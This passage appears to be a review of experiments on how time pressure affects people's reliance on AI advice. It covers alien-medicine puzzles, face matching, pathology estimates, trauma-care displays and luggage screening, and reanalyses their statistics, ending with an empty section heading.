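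Collins objects to calling any of this a bias. The participants had good reason to think that the AI was right 85% of the time, so by the odds rule they should have overruled it only when they were more than 85% sure of their own answer. We also can't tell from disagreement whether people were adjusting away from an anchor or following the AI until they found a reason not to, because extra time would make disagreement more likely in both cases.

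Rastogi and colleagues then tried to use time more efficiently. If extra time helps when the AI is likely to be wrong and hurts when it is likely to be right, people should spend their time on the cases where the AI is unsure. In a second experiment, 479 people judged 40 students, and the AI had low confidence about half of them. This AI lacked three of the ten facts, including study hours, so participants had something to add.

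| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy in all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

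Extra time alone made almost no difference here. In the cases the AI got wrong, people who had 25 seconds whenever it was unsure answered correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who had 17.5 seconds for every case. People without AI also had 25 seconds and got 61.8% of those cases right, so a lack of time can't explain why wrong advice misled the others.

Showing the AI's confidence as well raised accuracy on these mistakes to 43.8%, significantly more than in the other groups with AI (p = 0.003). No group saw the confidence label without the extra time, so the label alone may have caused the improvement. Unlike extra time, the label gave people a reason to doubt particular predictions.

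People who had only 10 seconds when the AI was confident agreed with it in 84% of those cases, compared with 88% for people who had 17.5 seconds. This contradicts the simple version of the theory, which predicts that people with less time will follow the AI more. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest cases. The groups with AI were also about as accurate as people alone because, as Collins points out, whatever made people in this experiment reject more wrong advice also made them reject more right advice.

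### More time to revise an answer

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants did spatial reasoning tasks and estimated quantities. They answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then revise their answer. The researchers set separate time limits for answering and for revising.

People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to revise, though they generally stuck to their first answers. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) interpret this result together with the student experiment as evidence of anchoring, because in both, people with less time stayed closer to whichever answer came first.

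The effect of limiting the time before the first answer depended on the task. If people anchor on their first answer, it is unclear whether a time limit should matter, because a rushed answer is still an anchor. If they compare confidence levels, a time limit should make them readier to take advice, because people who have barely looked at something should be less sure of their answer. The mixed results give that second idea little support, although people don't always feel less sure when they have seen less.

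The two experiments differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, which limits how directly they can be compared. A simpler explanation for what Cao and colleagues found is that people can't be persuaded by advice they haven't had time to consider. A better test would compare both procedures in one experiment, with and without time pressure.

### Prescribing medicine to aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) did this with logic puzzles in which participants play doctors to sick aliens. Each alien has a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. The best medicine accounts for the most symptoms.

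One alien, for example, is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. According to its rules, brain fog causes low blood pressure, and tranquilizers treat the combination of migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Tranquilizers account for four of the five symptoms. Another chain of rules leads from brain fog to broken bones and then to vitamins, which account for only three. The best medicine scores 1 point, any other medicine that works scores 0.5, and the rest score 0.

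The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it would have scored 0.70 on average by itself. It explained each recommendation by giving the intermediate symptom behind it, such as low blood pressure. People could quickly check this explanation against the rules, but it couldn't prove that no other medicine was better.

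Participants worked without AI, saw the AI's advice before answering, answered before seeing the advice, or had a random mix of all three. Under time pressure, they saw two timers. One counted down the time left in the session, and the other showed a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange near the end and red once the time was up. When participants answered first, the second timer then showed 20 seconds for revising. There was no penalty for running over.

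In the first experiment, 159 people worked for four blocks of five minutes, alternately with and without timers. Overreliance here means the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people followed. In the group that saw the advice first, it was 51% without timers and 56% with timers, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.13).

However, comparing blocks with and without timers could underestimate the effect of time pressure, because people also rushed in some blocks without timers. People who started without timers took their time at first, but after a block with timers they kept working fast even when the timers disappeared. People who started with timers may never have worked at an unhurried pace.

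In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned each of 316 new participants to work with or without timers for a single 20-minute block.

| | Score, no timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Answer-first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
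| Random mix | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, it made little difference whether the advice came first or second. People took about the same time, got similar scores and overrelied on the advice to a similar degree.

With timers, people in the advice-first group followed 59% of the AI's second-best or wrong recommendations, up from 41% without them (p = 0.008). In the answer-first group, the share rose from 36% to 44%, an increase Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. The larger increase in the advice-first group is what we would expect if a deadline anchors people to the first answer they see. But anchoring should also make the answer-first group follow the AI less under a deadline, and their overreliance rose slightly instead. Perhaps people didn't trust their rushed first answers enough to keep them, or 20 seconds was enough time to accept a suggestion but not to check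 it.

Advice nevertheless helped more under time pressure. Seeing it first raised the score by 11 points without timers (from 0.66 to 0.77) and by 23 points with them (from 0.51 to 0.74). The gain grew because timers lowered the score by 15 points for people without AI but by only 3 points for people who saw the advice first. The size of this change is uncertain, since only about 20 people worked without AI in each setting. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between the two gains.

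Overreliance rose by 18 points while the score fell by only 3, partly because people could over-rely on the AI only in the 40% of cases where its recommendation was second-best or wrong. The rise therefore affected about 7% of all cases, and in half of those the medicine may still have earned half a point. Even if people would otherwise have found the best medicine every time, the score would have fallen by only about 5 points.

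Speed matters too if more patients are waiting. Dividing the average score by the average time gives the approximate number of points per minute:

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Advice-first | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Answer-first | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Under time pressure, participants earned about 30% more points per minute when they saw the AI's advice first than when they answered first, because they took 41 seconds per alien instead of 55 and scored almost the same. Without time pressure, neither order had an advantage.

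Points per minute is a good measure only if a mistake is no worse than a missed opportunity. A wrong prescription can do harm as well as fail to help. If each point lost, besides failing to help, did more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a point earned did good, answer-first would do better under time pressure. With a fixed number of patients and enough time to see them all, the rate per minute wouldn't matter, and the scores gave no clear reason to prefer either procedure.

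The person and AI together look less impressive when compared with the AI alone. Under time pressure, the advice-first group scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the AI alone, and spent 41 seconds on each alien. Whether the gain of 0.04 justifies that time depends on what else people could do with it.

Swaroop and colleagues gave an easily checked explanation with every recommendation, so their experiment doesn't show how explanations contributed to these results. Explanations that take longer to check might be useless under a deadline, or people might accept recommendations even more readily without any explanation.

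### People who overrely, and advice that is rare

Some participants consistently overrelied much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups, "overreliers" and "not-overreliers". In the second experiment, participants' group in the first half predicted their group in the second half, both with and without timers (p < 0.0001).

The less reliant half achieved complementary performance, and the more reliant half did not. This follows partly from how the groups were defined, because following bad recommendations lowers the score. Swaroop and colleagues therefore also sorted people by their reliance in the first 10 minutes and compared their scores in the last 10, and found nearly the same result. That rules out luck as the main explanation, but the less reliant group may have been better at logic puzzles or more willing to work on them.

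Brief personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would overrely on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues also report that overreliers answered faster, but the correlations they give (−0.04 and −0.02) are far too small to match their p-values, so the strength of this link is unclear.

How often people see advice can also change how they use it. In 2022, Gali Noti and Yiling Chen trained a system to give people an AI's advice only when the AI was more likely than they were to predict correctly whether a defendant would reoffend. According to Swaroop and colleagues, this improved decisions, and people relied on the advice more when they saw it less often, which is called the scarcity effect.

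Swaroop and colleagues studied a group with a random mix of procedures, who saw advice before answering in only about a third of cases. Without timers, these people overrelied on advice shown first more than people who always saw it first (p = 0.001), and they spent 60 seconds on it instead of 76. The researchers had chosen at random when to show the advice, so its rarity did not indicate its quality. A system that shows advice only when it is probably right could benefit if people rely more on rare advice, but one that withholds advice for other reasons could make people less careful.

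Scarcity had no significant effect with timers. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the deadline had already raised overreliance and that scarcity didn't raise it further. They also note that a smaller effect might appear with a weaker deadline.

### Using answer-first to slow people down

Some systems deliberately require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice. Another was to show advice only on request. According to Swaroop and colleagues, requiring an answer first reduced overreliance, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from such features.

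Mastrianni and colleagues report that forcing people to answer before they see the advice, or delaying the advice, can make them less likely to accept correct advice as well as wrong advice. They also report that people find such systems less useful.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found this trade-off without a deadline. In three experiments, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, they saw the advice only if it contradicted their first answer. They were then less likely to follow it than when it appeared with the photographs. They rejected wrong advice more confidently, but also disregarded more correct advice, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

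With such an accurate AI, general scepticism is a poor strategy. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and makes mistakes independently of the AI. Then only the AI is right in 18.5% of cases, and only the person in 6%, so helpful advice is about three times as common as harmful advice. An obstacle to accepting advice would improve accuracy only if it blocked harmful advice at more than three times the rate it blocked helpful advice.

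Kokje and colleagues also found that people followed the AI's verdict more when they had to ask for it. People who ask are probably less sure of their own answer, so this doesn't necessarily mean that asking makes them more trusting. When people could ask for a rating of how similar the faces were, they followed the advice less, so the effect of letting people ask depends on what they are shown.

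It might be better to make people answer before seeing the advice only where that helps. In the alien experiment, Swaroop and colleagues looked at people who used both procedures, advice first and answer first, in random order under time pressure. On hard puzzles, overreliers scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same either way but were faster when the advice came first. The less reliant group scored about the same either way on hard puzzles and was faster when the advice came first.

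This suggests having overreliers answer hard questions before they see the AI's advice, and showing everyone else the advice straight away. But the analysis was exploratory, and the 138 people who had AI advice under time pressure were split into three groups, so the 15-point gain probably comes from about two dozen people. Nobody has tested the policy. A system that used it would need to identify overreliers, which requires cases where someone later learns that the AI was wrong. It would also need to recognise hard questions in advance, perhaps from the AI's uncertainty.

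The benefit of answering first may also depend on how people would otherwise approach the task. Swaroop and colleagues point out that unfamiliar logic puzzles already force people to think carefully, so making them answer first helps less than in a task where people tend to answer on instinct. Answering first also doesn't always slow people down. Swaroop and colleagues report that Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in the time radiologists spent between seeing the advice first and answering first.

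### Early and late help with open-ended work

When people write an argument instead of choosing an answer, early help can limit them even if none of it is wrong. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, then wrote an essay to justify accepting or rejecting the offer.

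Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes for a task that took people about 20 minutes in pilot tests without a time limit. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o during the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. The chatbot had access to all seven documents, and the researchers found no case in testing where it misrepresented them.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

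| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Zhi and colleagues found strong evidence that the effect of the chatbot's timing depends on how long people have (p < 0.001 for the interaction). People given 10 minutes wrote the best essays when they had the chatbot from the start, but people given 30 minutes did better when they started on their own.

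The evidence for each half of the reversal is weaker. With 10 minutes, early access and continuous access both beat late access, but neither was significantly better than having no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in their essay scores. The clearest finding is that people who started alone gained a lot from the extra 20 minutes, while people who started with the chatbot gained little.

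Late access to the chatbot was of little use to people in a hurry. They had 10 minutes in total, with the chatbot available for just over the last three, and 38% reported making little or no use of it. Late advice still helped people under time pressure in the alien task, probably because accepting a recommended medicine takes one click, while adding an argument to an essay requires reading and writing.

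Zhi and colleagues suggest that early help anchored people to their initial thoughts. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people without the chatbot made 2.1 more arguments that did not overlap with anything a chatbot had told them, and people with late access made 1.8 more. The increase was 0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access. The comparison between early and late access is especially useful because, with 30 minutes, both groups had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked alone for 20, and differed only in which came first.

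Another explanation is that people who started with the chatbot read less. While writing, people with continuous access opened 2.4 documents on average, compared with 3.6 for people who had no chatbot. Afterwards, they correctly summarised 2.0 of the seven documents from memory, compared with 3.0 for people without it. Many had used the chatbot for summaries or to check facts, so they may have felt they already knew the documents' contents. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from a pull towards the chatbot's opinion.

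The scores also measure how well people argued, not whether they made the right decision. An essay can earn many points by listing arguments for only one side, so Zhi and colleagues also measured the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. When people had 30 minutes, this difference was 4.4 for those without the chatbot and 3.4 for those with late access to it, although both groups made about the same number of arguments.

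In the late group, 15 of the 48 people narrowed the difference between their arguments for and against the offer during the last 10 minutes, while the chatbot was available. Eight of them had written only arguments against the offer, and they added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One finished an essay, asked the chatbot for the pros and cons of the offer, and then added the financial benefits of accepting it.

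## Time pressure in face matching, pathology and emergency care

Prescribing medicine to aliens was an artificial task, but border officers, pathologists and emergency doctors also make decisions under time pressure in their jobs. For them, it matters whether a deadline makes AI advice more useful, makes its errors more harmful, or both.

Both can happen at once, because advice leads people to correct some wrong answers and abandon some right ones. A deadline can increase the number of corrections even if people treat advice as before, because people in a hurry make more mistakes that an accurate AI can correct. They also have fewer right answers to abandon. Changing their minds more often therefore doesn't by itself show that they have become less critical.

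### Faces that disappear after two seconds

When people judge whether two photographs show the same stranger, they typically get 20% to 30% of pairs wrong in standard tests, and some people who check faces for a living do no better. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 people in the United States. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds.

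Participants said whether the faces belonged to the same person and whether their answer was a guess, probably right or definitely right. They had no time limit for answering. Then they saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and gave their final answer, without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. It was wrong about two of the 26 pairs shown at each viewing time.

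The paper reports final accuracy and the average of first and final accuracy at each viewing time, so we can calculate accuracy before the advice. At 2 seconds, for example, the average was 70.2% and final accuracy was 77.6%, so first answers were right 62.8% of the time (2 × 70.2 − 77.6).

| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Gain in points | Gain as a share of first mistakes |
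|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 40% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 40% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 38% |

The advice helped people significantly more when they had 2 seconds to look than when they had 10 (p = 0.005). Cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 lowered their scores by 4.8 points without the advice and by 2.2 points with it.

This may be because the advice removed about the same share of people's mistakes at every viewing time (last column), while people made more mistakes when they had less time to look. They also changed their verdict more often, in 17.7% of trials at 2 seconds compared with 14.8% at 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues point out that people who are wrong more often have more chances to switch to an accurate system's answer. So "reliance" rose with time pressure mainly because people needed the advice more often,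 and there is little sign that they became much more willing to give way in any given disagreement.

An earlier experiment with an easier set of faces fits this explanation. Its results followed the same pattern but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues suspect that participants did too well alone for the advice to help much.

At every viewing time, people with advice remained 12 to 15 points below the system's own 92.3%. They could have matched it by accepting every verdict, and they knew how accurate it was. Their confidence in their first answer explains some of this reluctance:

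| First answer | Changed after correct advice | Changed after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 6.7% | 6.7% |

These percentages overstate how stubborn people were, because they include answers the system agreed with. About 43% of guesses were initially wrong, so when correct advice contradicted a guess, people changed it roughly 70% of the time (30/43). About 26% of the "definitely" answers were wrong, and people corrected roughly a quarter of those.

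They should have corrected many more. "Definitely" answers were right 74% of the time, odds of 2.8 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 for the system. If the person's and the system's mistakes were independent, the system was about four times as likely to be right when it disagreed with a "definitely" answer. People had no feedback to learn this from, and comparing confidence, which guides advice-taking in other experiments, misled them here.

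It is less clear whether time pressure makes people accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell after the advice by 44% of its starting level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. These figures suggest that people caught fewer errors under pressure, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.29). Each participant saw only two such pairs per viewing time, so the experiment was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect.

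The system is so accurate that even if people accepted considerably more of its errors, their average accuracy would barely change. Over the whole experiment, people switched from wrong to right 1,513 times after correct advice and from right to wrong 138 times after wrong advice, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Accepted errors still matter at a border, where a human officer is there partly to catch impostors whom the system lets through. One of the system's two mistakes at each viewing time was to judge two different people to be the same person.

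### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

The participants in that experiment were members of the public. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, most with more than 15 years of experience. These participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate before some genetic tests because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative and lead to the wrong treatment.

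The experts judged 20 tissue images without AI and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round. Unlike the faces in the face-matching study, the tissue was visible alongside the advice.

| Average error in percentage points | Alone | With AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
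| Countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 | 3.1 |

As with the faces, the AI appears to have helped more under time pressure, but here the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46 for the interaction).

Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate of the proportion of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 decisions made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone accepted the AI's error and gave a wrong estimate.

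These errors were equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 decisions under each condition. But they were more severe under time pressure. In these cases, the final estimate was off from the truth by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

Suppose that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells and the AI estimates 10%. After seeing the AI's estimate, one pathologist changes theirs from 38% to 23%, and another from 38% to 12%. Each has given up a correct judgment, so the two errors count equally towards frequency, but the second is much more severe. If the estimate is used only to decide whether to go ahead with sequencing, both pathologists make the same mistake. The difference matters if someone uses the percentage itself, or if a colleague would double-check a borderline 23% but not a clear 12%.

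The evidence that pressure increased severity is weak. Rosbach and colleagues compared the averages without a statistical test because they had only 19 cases on each side. A rough calculation from the reported standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.19, so chance could well explain the difference. Even if the increase is real, it is small compared with the benefit of the advice. An extra 8 points of error in 7% of decisions adds about 0.6 points to the average error, and the AI still reduced the average error under pressure by 3.1 points.

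Average error fell, but right advice replaced a wrong judgment in only 29 decisions, compared with the 38 in which wrong advice replaced a right one. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the 11-to-1 benefit from the face experiment. A likely reason is the quality of the AI, a real model trained on images from only one of the three collections in the test. It was very accurate on about half of the images but often well off on the rest. An AI like this can bring many estimates a little closer to the truth and still push some to the wrong side of the threshold that decides treatment.

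Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without any advice. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will rarely give identical answers, and every expert had AI for the second estimate. A comparison group working without AI both times would show how many such changes occur when experts simply look again.

### Relying more, or just estimating less steadily?

The experts' score on the normalised measure of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In a regression predicting the final estimate from the expert's own first estimate and the AI's, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight on the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring on the AI.

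That may be true, but unsteady estimates could also produce part of the pattern. The normalised measure counts any move away from the first estimate as reliance, even a move away from the advice. If experts give more variable estimates when hurried, their first and second estimates will differ more, which raises the score. More variable first estimates would also predict the final ones less well, which would lower their weight in the regression. And if hurried judgments are worse, it is sensible to give them less weight, whatever the reason.

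The experts gave a weight of 0.74 to the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference may show that they could tell good advice from bad, but experts who ignored the AI and made better second estimates would also move towards the AI's estimate in the first case and away from it in the second. The weight of 0.30 is more informative, because it suggests that the experts couldn't fully disregard poor advice.

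The experts rated their confidence on a five-point scale after every estimate. Their reliance scores were lower when they were more confident in their unaided estimate (by 0.03 per point of confidence, p = 0.050) and higher when they were more confident in the estimate they made with AI (by 0.08 per point, p < 0.001).

These results are compatible because the ratings measure different things. The experts gave the first rating two weeks before they saw the advice, so it reflects their self-confidence, which was also associated with less reliance on advice in other experiments. The second rating measures their confidence in an answer that the advice had already influenced. The data show only that this confidence is correlated with dependence on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling confident while using AI may increase dependence on it, but the reverse seems at least as likely,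 since an expert whose answer ends up close to the AI's has a reason to feel surer of it.

More experienced experts also relied on the AI less. Across four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15, each step up was associated with a reliance score 0.06 lower (p < 0.001). Relying on it less may not have made them more accurate.

An AI's error can do harm even when it doesn't change anyone's mind. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) studied cases in the same task where the AI repeated a mistake the expert had already made. Experts aligned more closely with the advice in these cases, which the researchers call confirmation bias. Time pressure appeared to weaken this link, though it should have strengthened it if deadlines made people accept everything more readily. It is hard to know how much of the alignment the AI caused, because an expert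 who would have repeated the mistake anyway will also end up close to advice that contains it.

### Decisions in the trauma room

A doctor treating an injured child receives new information by the minute and may have to act before it is complete, whereas a pathologist can look at an image again. Mastrianni and colleagues designed an AI display for this setting and tested it online with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers from six hospital systems in the United States. The analysis of decisions included only 34 of them because of a technical problem.

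Each participant worked through 12 cases adapted from real ones. A voice took about a minute and a half to read out the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. They could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the voice stopped, and a clock on the screen counted down.

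Participants had no AI in three cases. In another three, a display collected the findings and marked the abnormal ones while a voice read out the report. In the remaining six, the display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made 9 of its 12 recommendations correct. They warned participants that it could make mistakes but didn't say how often.

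| | Right, if settled during the report | Right, if settled afterwards | Odds of being right, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% | – |
| Summary | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.98) |
| Summary and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Providers did significantly better with the summary and recommendation than with no AI (p = 0.01). The summary alone made no significant difference, but the interval for its effect includes a substantial benefit. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.15), so the results don't establish that adding the recommendation helped.

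The timing makes it doubtful that the recommendations caused most of the improvement. In a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the provider had answered and moved on before it appeared. Providers changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation only 15 times, less than 4% of the 408 decisions in these cases. They changed a right answer to a wrong one twice after seeing an incorrect recommendation.

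Answers settled during the report were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases, compared with 55% in the summary cases, even though the two displays looked the same until the report ended. Some of this gap arises because a provider who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation is not counted in the table as having settled early. But 15 corrections are too few to explain the whole gap, so chance or differences between the cases probably contributed.

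When providers saw the recommendation, 65% of their decisions were right if it was correct and 51% if it was wrong. This gap may overstate the harm done by wrong recommendations, because the researchers placed all of them on borderline decisions, which were harder anyway.

Neither display significantly changed how long providers took to give a first or final answer. About half of the first answers came before any findings from the physical examination. Most providers already had an answer to compare with the recommendation when it arrived, so for many of them a display that looks advice-first worked as an answer-first one.

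This experiment shows that experts can benefit from an AI display when making decisions under a time limit. It can't show whether time pressure changes the effect of AI, because every case had a time limit. The limit also seems to have been fairly generous, since participants ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions.

Participants disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations from the AI. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation as a reason to stop and think, while a surgeon found it "discomfiting" to receive one that conflicted with their own decision. A surgical resident worried that, as a junior doctor, they would be afraid to go against the AI. Several participants wondered what would happen legally if they overruled the AI and were wrong.

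Few had such worries about the summaries, which they tended to regard as objective. But a summary of the findings so far can draw attention to the wrong one, and it doesn't show which examinations the team has yet to do. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the display also list missing information, so that doctors can consider whether to wait for it.

### Luggage screening and the opposite claim

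Rosbach and colleagues cite work on luggage screening as evidence that time pressure can make people rely on automation less, rather than more. In that work, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of a bag, either alone or with an automated aid. They saw the aid's advice before inspecting the bag in the first experiment and afterwards in the second.

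When the advice came first, time pressure lowered performance whether or not people had the aid. When the advice came second, time pressure lowered performance only for people without the aid. Time pressure never improved performance. People with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

These results are about performance and don't establish that reliance fell. They do count against the idea that people in a hurry simply let the aid decide. If participants who saw the advice first had followed a highly reliable aid much more when they were short of time, their performance should have held up. Perhaps they tried to check the advice but ran out of time, so they neither searched properly nor fully trusted the aid. This explanation is a guess. The comparison between seeing the advice first and seeing it second is across two separate experiments, and the alien task showed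 no such difference between the two orders.

Other laboratory studies report the increase in reliance that Rieger and Manzey did not see reflected in performance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier finding by Rice and Keller (2009) that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it, whereas people under pressure followed it and did as well or better. A deadline helps in that situation because it stops people from overruling an aid that is better than they are, though the later paper's title indicates that this benefit is limited.

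### What the clock takes away

"Time pressure" covers several different restrictions, and they need not affect reliance in the same way.

| Task | What the limit restricts | What people can check once they have the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Time to look; no limit on answering | Only their memory of the faces |
| Tumour cells | A 10-second countdown for each image | The image, during the countdown |
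| Trauma cases | Time to listen and decide | The summary on the display, if there is one |
| Luggage, advice first | Time to inspect the bag | The bag, during the inspection |
| Luggage, advice second | Time to inspect the bag | What they found during the inspection |

A short viewing time leaves people with weaker evidence of their own but plenty of time to consider the advice. If they weigh both sensibly, they should follow an accurate AI more often, as people in the face experiment did. A short time to revise can make people follow the AI less often, as it did in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

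If the material stays on the screen, people have to examine it and check the AI in the same few seconds. How they divide that time depends on how much effort a check takes. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey tracked this effort by hiding a simulated medical image and letting participants uncover parts of it with the mouse as they searched for target letters. People uncovered less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had a highly reliable aid. The aid prevented time pressure from harming their performance, so searching less did not make them less accurate here. But they still did worse than the aid alone, so their own searching did not improve on its results.

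How long a check takes also depends on the AI's advice. If the AI flags a weapon in a bag, a screener can confirm it by finding the weapon and then stop. If it marks the bag as safe, the screener can confirm this only by searching the whole bag. A deadline should therefore weaken checks on "safe" verdicts the most, and at an airport a wrong "safe" verdict can let a weapon through.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey's *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021) provides some support for this. The study used the same mouse technique with 45 novices, who had 5 or 10 seconds per bag. People with less time uncovered less of the bags without a weapon. We would expect this even without an aid, because someone who finds a weapon can stop early anyway. The result therefore shows where a deadline cuts the search short rather than how it changes trust in the aid.

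In that experiment the aid was right 85% of the time, and people did worse with it than without it. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to the aid being only moderately reliable compared with what people could do alone. In the face experiment, an AI that was right 92% of the time advised people who were right 65% of the time. The gap in skill between people and the AI may explain more of the difference between these studies' results than the time limits do. A deadline that makes people follow the AI more will tend to help when the AI is much better than they are, but will help little when it is no better.

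Experiments that varied viewing time and revision time separately, with and without the material on the screen, could show how much each kind of limit matters. But they would not reproduce the pressure people feel at work. Pathologists are usually short of time because many samples are waiting, not because each one has a countdown, and they can hurry through an easy case to spend longer on a difficult one. Hua and colleagues propose testing a time limit on the whole session for this reason.

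In emergencies, stress also affects how people work together. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-practised checklist actions, but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. In their own interviews with 25 emergency medical clinicians, participants worried that AI would be unreliable, limit their professional autonomy and interrupt their work. An AI that improves one doctor's answers in an online test could still slow down a team if its members have to stop and agree on whether to believe it.

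## Stakes, penalties and incentives

In an emergency, people are under pressure from the possible consequences as well as the lack of time. Higher stakes should make people check AI advice more carefully, and in the maze experiment a larger bonus did reduce overreliance. But higher stakes can also cause stress or make people want to share the blame with a machine.

Even careful checking doesn't always pay. Suppose a right decision is worth S more than a wrong one, the AI is right with probability q, and checking takes effort worth λ. Checking corrects a share d of the AI's errors, but it also leads people to abandon a share f of its right answers. Compared with simply accepting the advice, checking is worthwhile if

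S × [(1 − q)d − qf] > λ

If the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking corrects half of its errors but spoils 5% of its right answers, checking changes the chance of a right answer by 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. It is then worth up to 6 pence of effort when £1 is at stake, and up to £6 when £100 is. But if checking spoils 15% of the right answers, the change is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02, and checking does harm at any stake. People who don't realise this will check more as the stakes rise and make worse decisions.

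Stakes also affect which decision is sensible. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. She may then be right to follow an AI's warning that she thinks is probably false. An experiment that counts only right and wrong answers would record this as overreliance whenever the patient turns out to be healthy.

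### Losing money for wrong answers

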